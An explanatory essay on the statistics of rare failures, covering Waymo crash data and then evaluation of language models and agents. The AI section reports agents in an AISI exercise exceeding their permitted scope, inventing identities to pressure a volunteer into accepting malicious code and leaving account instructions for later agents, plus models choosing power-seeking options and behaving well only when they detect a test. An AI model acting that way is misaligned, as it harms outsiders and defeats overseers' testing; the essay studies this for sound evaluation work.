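That article reviews 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. Waymo's own mistakes were mostly stops in the wrong place. The descriptions come from Waymo's reports, but they fit the breakdown by crash type, in which injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark (15 against 404) and rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it (88 against 169).

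The average human driver may be too easy a benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody publishes comparable mileage for sober drivers or taxi drivers. A study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles partly answers the objection. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars account for little of the gap. Empty seats don't account for much of it either. A robotaxi has no driver to hurt and sometimes no passengers, but its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

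### An interval from three crashes

The 95% reduction in serious crashes rests on three events, two of them in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix. To see how much three events can support, an analyst can calculate an *exact Poisson interval*, the method Waymo uses for its rates. It treats crashes as independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The upper limit is the average count μ at which three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

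*e*^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

The solution, 8.77, is the upper limit on the average number of crashes. The lower limit is 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right. Three events are too few to measure the rate precisely, but enough to show that it is far below the benchmark.

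Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it has had none there. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

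The reported reduction has also grown without new information about what happens in a serious crash. Waymo reported a 92% reduction after 170.7 million miles in December 2025 and 94% after 220.6 million in March 2026. Both figures imply the same three crashes. The next 100 million miles added none, which would happen about one time in six even if the cars had not improved.

The count could still change, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report. Later crashes will also affect it. Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a crash involving two Waymo cars on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries. If both cars were driving themselves and both were hit, Waymo's method would add two to the count, because it counts vehicles. On the June mileage, five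 events instead of three would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. Two events from the same crash would also clearly violate the independence that the Poisson interval assumes.

### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The paper covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers started with the crash reports that all the companies had sent to NHTSA. After removing hundreds of duplicates, they discarded about a quarter of the remaining incidents, such as those in which the automation was off or no real crash took place, and kept 736.

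Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that most people would never report to the police. The researchers therefore judged which of the 736 crashes a reasonable driver would have reported. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. About 22% qualified, including 64 that involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

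| Where | Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four cities | 68% lower |

Waymo had 64 crashes where about 200 would be expected, so the exact confidence interval for the overall reduction is about 59% to 75%. The uncertainty in the researchers' judgements is harder to calculate, but even if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the rate would still be 36% below the human one. The Austin result means little because Waymo had driven few miles there.

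The IIHS study differs most from Waymo's own figures in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two cover different years, and IIHS also included crashes that only damaged property. A car covered in expensive sensors reaches the damage threshold for a police report sooner than an ordinary one. For injury crashes in all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost exactly what Waymo reports.

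This agreement is useful, but the studies share some of their data. IIHS had to rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". The study could not estimate a rate for any other company, because no other company publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports, but that mix does not show how often any company's cars crash. IIHS concludes that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", and that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

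### Why 271 million miles do not settle the question of deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million failure-free miles would show that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but the number applies only to a record without a death, and they have been in two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a driver going 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light and killed a person in one of them, which then bumped an empty Waymo, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026). In the other crash, according to an opinion piece in City Journal, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, was struck by another vehicle and later died.

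It is hard to see how the Waymo could have avoided the first crash. But the human death rate also includes crashes that drivers could not have avoided, so a fair comparison has to count both Waymo crashes. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, and RAND's human rate of 1.09 is well inside that range. A test designed from the start to allow two deaths would need about 578 million miles.

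The RAND benchmark is also a poor match for this fleet. It is a national average over all roads, including freeways and rural roads, whereas Waymo's record comes from city streets. Correcting for road type could raise or lower the benchmark. The benchmark also counts deaths per mile rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which makes it too strict for a company whose car may be one of several in a crash.

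The total also pools every version of the software since driverless service began, although more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Waymo argues that recent miles dominate and that splitting them would weaken the statistics. That is a fair argument for deaths, but no longer for serious injuries. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that a single version has a serious-crash rate below the human benchmark, and the fleet now drives that far in under four weeks. Waymo could publish such results for each major release, which would reduce the need to assume that the old record still applies after an update.

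A fleet's record is also limited to the conditions it has driven in. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snow, so neither its record of 271 million miles nor the benchmark includes any. That record is therefore no evidence of how safely its cars would drive through a winter in Denver, where Waymo announced in July 2026 that it was preparing for driverless operation.

Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, argued that Waymo would need about 20 years without a single death to show that it was as safe as the average human driver. The essay carries no date, but it describes a service with just over 50,000 paid rides a week, which suggests 2024. He assumed one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers, so that 300 million clean miles would be enough, and rides of five to seven miles:

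300,000,000 / (50,000 × 6 × 52) ≈ 19 years

Koopman also assumed that no software update would introduce a new defect, which he called wildly favourable to Waymo. The 20-year estimate is now out of date because the fleet has grown and covers 300 million miles in about a year and a half. He had allowed for growth, though, and still expected the question to stay open for many years. The test will take longer because his condition of zero deaths has already failed, and his concern that updates could introduce defects applies to a fleet of any size.

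Waymo's stated position on deaths is closer to Koopman's than its publicity suggests. The company says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it publishes no separate comparison of them. It has published the benchmark it intends to use, and says it will make the comparison once its power calculations show that it could detect a difference. Choosing the benchmark in advance is good practice because it stops the company from later picking whichever one makes its results look best.

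In the meantime, Waymo offers indirect evidence. Its software obeys speed limits and cannot be impaired by alcohol. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the expectation that Waymo's cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do, but simulations of crashes that humans caused cannot include the crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

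Inferring fewer deaths from the 95% fall in serious crashes assumes that deaths are about the same share of serious crashes for both kinds of driver. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal. For all vehicles in New York, the share is about one in 13, according to figures quoted by City Journal. Three crashes are far too few to show whether the shares differ, and New York's broad definition of serious injury further complicates the comparison.

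### The dispute over New York's ride-hail drivers

In July 2026 the advocacy group Open Plans and a research programme at Hunter College published *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, which argued that robotaxis should be compared with the professional drivers they would replace. It found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, but a "significantly higher rate" of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Newspapers reported the rate as 1.5 times higher.

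The number came from three Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles across the country (0.014 per million miles) and 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles by New York's for-hire fleet (0.009 per million miles). The report's confidence interval for the for-hire fleet, 0.005 to 0.015, lies entirely within the one for Waymo, 0.003 to 0.040. If the true rates were equal, Waymo would still have three or more of the 19 crashes about 36% of the time. The result also depends heavily on each crash. Without the one in San Francisco, in which a speeding driver hit a line of stationary cars, Waymo would have two crashes and the two rates would be practically identical.

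The more serious fault was that the comparison used different definitions of serious injury. According to City Journal, the for-hire count covered only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability, a much narrower category than the one used for other vehicles. It included 16 for-hire crashes, compared with 15 fatal ones, which would imply that taxi drivers almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone. If their ratio of serious to fatal crashes matched the whole city's, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about one-eighth of theirs.

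By early August the researchers had retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data and in its definitions of serious crashes, according to an editor's note added to Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The retraction does not prove City Journal's figure of one-eighth, which depends on an assumed ratio. Kelly McGuinness, who co-wrote the report, had told Nessen that claims for Waymo's safety were weak because its cars "just haven't driven enough". She had a point about deaths, but three crashes were also too few to support calling Waymo more dangerous than professional drivers.

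### Failures that a good average conceals

In January 2026, Zipper objected in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that driverless cars make mistakes no person would, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that what matters is how often each kind of driver does something dangerous, and that Waymo's cars do so 80% to 90% less often by a wide range of measures. The record on injuries supports The Argument. But a car with a low average failure rate can still fail almost every time it meets a certain situation, and several such failures came to light in the following months.

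From early April 2026, Waymo cars in California and Arizona drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones more than a dozen times. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* and Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) report. A month earlier it had recalled about 3,800 cars because they could drive into flooded roads with higher speed limits, as an empty car had done in San Antonio. Both numbers are close to the size of the whole fleet. Thousands of cars running the same software are likely to misread a closure sign in the same way, whereas one human driver's misreading doesn't affect other drivers.

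None of this would have appeared in the comparison with human drivers, because that comparison excludes freeways and because a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything does not add to a crash rate.

School buses are a clearer case because they run on ordinary streets. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its lights are flashing to let children on or off. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped buses. According to Geo News, federal investigators are now looking into another such incident that happened after the recall, in January 2026.

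An example with invented numbers shows how little a fault like this can affect the average. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once in every 100,000 miles and illegally passes one bus in ten, and one illegal pass in 1,000 seriously injures a child. In 271 million miles, the cars would pass about 270 buses illegally, but the chance that any child was seriously injured would be only 24%. The rate of serious crashes would rise by 0.001 per million miles, less than a tenth of Waymo's present rate, though parents who saw the cars pass could reasonably judge the risk to be more serious than that average suggests.

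Checking a known failure mode also takes much less testing than estimating an average failure rate. For example, 299 failure-free staged encounters with a stopped bus would support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in such encounters. A large fleet can help find these modes. At four million miles a week, a mistake that happens once in a million miles occurs about four times a week, and the company can detect it if it looks for illegal passes and wrong turns as well as crashes.

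Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, whatever the net statistics eventually show. Incidents also deserve attention on statistical grounds, because a mistake that recurs after a repair is evidence that the repair covered only some of the situations that cause it. Freeway closures may be an example. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported a further recall in November 2026, after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and wrote that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways because it had no final fix. If those entries came after the June update, the update fixed the cars' behaviour in the construction zones the engineers had seen without solving the general problem of recognising a closed road.

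## Testing language models and software agents for rare behaviour

Testers can give a *language model*, a program that writes text in response to a prompt, the same prompt thousands of times at little cost, whereas testers of driverless cars can never repeat exactly the same moment of traffic. This repetition is useful because even very rare failures matter when a model has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

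### What counts as a trial

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random using those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. A trial of an agent is usually one complete run of a task.

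The failure rate is again the sum of π(*x*) *f*(*x*), where *x* is now a prompt or a task. Repeating one task measures *f* only for that task. Suppose testers run an agent 30 times on each of 100 tasks and see no failures. If they treat the 3,000 runs as independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But suppose the agent deletes the user's files every time it gets a certain kind of task, and 2% of real tasks are of that kind. There is a 13% chance that the 100 tasks include none of that kind, so the testers could see no failures from an agent that fails 20 times as often as their limit.

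Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its average score is

(*V*_b + *V*_w / *K*) / *n*

where *V*_b is the variance between questions and *V*_w the average variance between answers to the same question. Repeats reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so *V*_b is 1/12 and *V*_w is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

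Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses, reduces the variation between answers. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. It is especially unwise when looking for rare failures, because at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable token and unlikely answers disappear.

### Questions that come in groups

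Many tests include several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages. The scores in each group tend to rise and fall together, like the robot's crossings within a session. Miller corrects for this with a *clustered standard error*:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same group. If scores within groups are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they are identical, each group counts as one question. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public tests. The last column follows from the ratio of the two:

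| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less than half as much independent evidence.

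These standard errors are reliable only with many questions and some failures. If every score is perfect, both formulas give a standard error of zero, so a tester would report complete certainty after ten clean runs. An exact interval avoids this for independent trials. For grouped trials, testers can use a *hierarchical model*, which estimates a separate failure rate for each task and how much those rates vary. Suppose earlier tests suggest that failure rates average 2% across tasks, and that this average deserves as much weight as ten runs of a new task. If the agent then fails once in ten runs of that task, the estimate is 6% instead of the raw 10%, and if it never fails, the estimate is 1% instead of zero.

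NIST's guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) recommends a form of logistic regression that can estimate how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the spread of results. This should make ordinary benchmark results more reliable. It helps less with failures nobody has seen, because the estimate of their rate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution of failure rates.

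### Ten agent runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran seven models as agents on two *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which the agent must solve a hacking problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

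The rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. The exact 95% interval works as it did for Waymo's serious crashes, but with a fixed number of runs. Its upper end is the probability *p* that solves

Σ C(122, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²²⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over *k* = 0 to 10

where C(122, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from 122. The solution is 14.6%, and the lower end is 4.0%. Results for the separate models follow from AISI's counts:

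| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The 8% depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all seven had counted equally, the average would have been 3.4%.

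The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity. If the dependence halved the effective sample size, to five runs in 61, the interval would widen to between 3% and 18%. This correction is rough because the later agents worked in an environment that an earlier one had changed.

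None of these intervals describes ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible within the agent's permitted scope. If one in 10,000 ordinary runs resembled these, and agents behaved the same way in it, such runs would add about eight incidents per million runs. The failure rate in the other 9,999 is unknown because AISI did not test runs of that kind.

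### Separating the causes with a factorial experiment

AISI's exercise was a small factorial experiment with seven models and two ranges. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looks real, since two models with the same rate would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. However, the shared accounts make that calculation less reliable. The effect of internet access can't be estimated because every agent had it. The faulty prompt was an unplanned factor, and it can't explain every case, because some agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions.

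A planned experiment could vary the model, the prompt (with or without a ban on contacting outsiders), the tools (open internet or approved sites only) and the task (solvable or not). Two levels of each factor give 16 combinations, and running each combination ten times would give 80 runs at each level of every factor. About 68 independent runs per level are enough to detect a fall in unsanctioned actions from 21% to 5% with 80% power, according to the power formula for comparing two proportions. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.1% would take about 1,060 runs per level.

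The testers would need many different tasks at each level, or they would learn only about the ranges they built. They would also have to reset every account and message board between runs. A simulated internet would protect outsiders, but the agent might more easily tell that it was being tested.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. They compared the most predictable answer to each request with 10,000 random ones, using another model as a judge. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was:

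| Model | One predictable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The usual practice of testing each request once would have made the last four models look nearly the same.

With so many answers, the judge's mistakes can matter as much as the model's failures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful one. The actual judge's error rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much above two in 100,000. But the other models phrase their refusals differently, so the judge's errors could still explain some of their higher figures. People would have to check the flagged answers to find out.

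### Forecasting the worst query

A company also needs to know how a model will respond to requests it hasn't tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first estimates each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even when no answer in the test is harmful, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the company can extrapolate from the pattern among the highest to a larger number of queries.

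The method is an application of extreme value theory. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and ranks the scores. For the ten highest, it fits a straight line

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The worst of *n* queries should have a score near the point where *S* is 1/*n*, which is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting this score back gives the forecast probability.

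A straight line in these units means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a reduction of a quarter, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
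|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few riskiest queries in the test. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 2% to 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve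 to all the scores.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. In most of these tests, only one particular sentence counted as "harmful", chosen because the researchers could compute its probability without sampling. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a revealing keyword, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed 50%.

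The same approach worked for unwanted choices that no user had asked for. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different job descriptions and multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase the model's power. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by five percentage points on average. However, answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

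A worst-query forecast can also understate the total risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this *aggregate risk*. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts for 7,725 queries, 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They used 30% of the queries to predict the worst of the rest, and reported that the predictions closely matched the results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. The result is therefore good evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings of familiar requests, but much weaker evidence that they work for new requests.

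### Probabilities too small to sample

The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which are slow to measure by plain sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models with one, two or four layers, and always took the model's most probable next token as its output. The task was to estimate how often the output would be a particular token whose true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for the token to be likely to appear even once in plain sampling.

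For importance sampling, Wu and Hilton measured how much each input token raised the model's score for the target and picked helpful tokens more often.

Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, estimates the target's probability without having to find an input that produces it. It records the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which the model computes its output, for 65,536 ordinary inputs. It splits each set into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, creating about 4.3 billion artificial sets. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the target token. It can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still be dependent.

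Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in these experiments, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding an input that produces the rare output, which can be infeasible. For example, if a model computed a secure hash (a scrambled code for its input), nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

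Wu and Hilton estimated the "true" probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that sample, so its "true" probability has a relative error of nearly 50%. Many of the methods' estimates were also zero, which the chosen score could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a tester in practice would not have those probabilities.

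Parulekar and Liu repeated the tests with a score that allows estimates of zero, and added a form of multilevel splitting that works on the activations. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tended to overestimate, while splitting was closer to the truth on average but its estimates varied more. Which of these two methods did better depended on the penalty for underestimates. A cautious tester might prefer a method that usually overestimates, but that tendency does not provide an upper confidence bound.

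Real failures usually involve a whole answer rather than a single token. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy by adjusting its activations, a technique called *steering*. They then drew answers from the copy and used importance sampling to reweight them to match the original model. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the copy one time in five. Then 500 answers from the copy would include about 100 harmful ones, with an average weight of 0.0005. The same number of answers from the original would have a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

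The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests where none of those samples was harmful, so it could not check probabilities much below one in 10,000, yet some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. As with the robot that hits slow vans, the estimate will be too low if the original model fails in a way that the copy rarely does. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

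Liu and colleagues split half-written answers instead of using an unsafe copy of the model. Suppose the model has begun 1,000 answers, and ten of them look likely to end badly. Together, these ten carry 1% of the total weight. If the method sorts the answers into five groups, with the ten in a group of their own, and gives each group 200 continuations, the dangerous group gets 200 continuations instead of ten, and each has a weight of 0.01/200. The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it unreliable in any one test.

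Other researchers are trying to extend these methods. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for complete texts that are far too rare for direct sampling to detect. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates expected output without sampling, but it works only for simple, untrained networks.

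### Users who search for failures

All these estimates assume that queries arrive from a fixed distribution. A van's speed doesn't depend on which speeds the robot handles badly, but some users of language models deliberately look for prompts that make the model fail. They change π(*x*) in response to *f*(*x*), so the system has no fixed operational profile, and past queries can be a poor guide to future ones. Jones and colleagues tested only simulated adversaries who do not adapt.

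Rewording alone can make a huge difference. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probabilities of a harmful answer were:

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
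| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

If the rewording that works on Phi-4 makes up one query in a billion, it adds about two harmful answers per ten billion queries. If someone posts it on a popular forum and its share rises to one query in 10,000, it adds 19 harmful answers per million queries. That is a 100,000-fold increase with no change to the model.

Testers can still estimate how likely a user is to succeed within a given number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a one in 10,000 chance of success, a user who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company blocks the user's account after 100 attempts, the chance is 1%. But a user who knows a wording that works 19% of the time has a 65% chance within five attempts, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how well the testers searched for such wordings.

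### Models that recognise a test

The text a language model receives may contain clues that it is in a test, such as invented company names or a puzzle with a hidden answer. If the model behaves differently when it detects such clues, its test results are not a sample of its behaviour in service.

Suppose the model recognises a share *s* of the tests and never fails in those, but otherwise fails at the same rate *r* as in service. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − *s*)*r*, and after *n* independent clean trials the upper confidence bound on *r* is about 3/((1 − *s*)*n*). For 3,000 clean trials:

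| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper confidence bound on the failure rate in service |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No limit |

More trials of the same kind help only if *s* is below one, and the testers don't know *s*. They could discard the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. If 900 of the 3,000 runs contain such a remark, the other 2,100 give a bound of 0.14%. But that bound assumes the model always writes down its suspicions. The discarded runs may also include most of the situations where a serious failure was possible, because a dramatic opportunity to misbehave suggests a test.

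A model that thinks it is being tested can also look worse than it is. An agent that thinks it is in a game may attack targets it would leave alone if it thought they were real. AISI has not been able to establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The 8% could therefore be too high or too low even as an estimate for agents that do the same tasks outside a test.

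Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in service, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over that distribution. They might be able to estimate this by activation extrapolation even if nobody could write inputs that convincingly imitate real use. So far, Wu and Hilton have checked their estimates only on single tokens from models with at most four layers.
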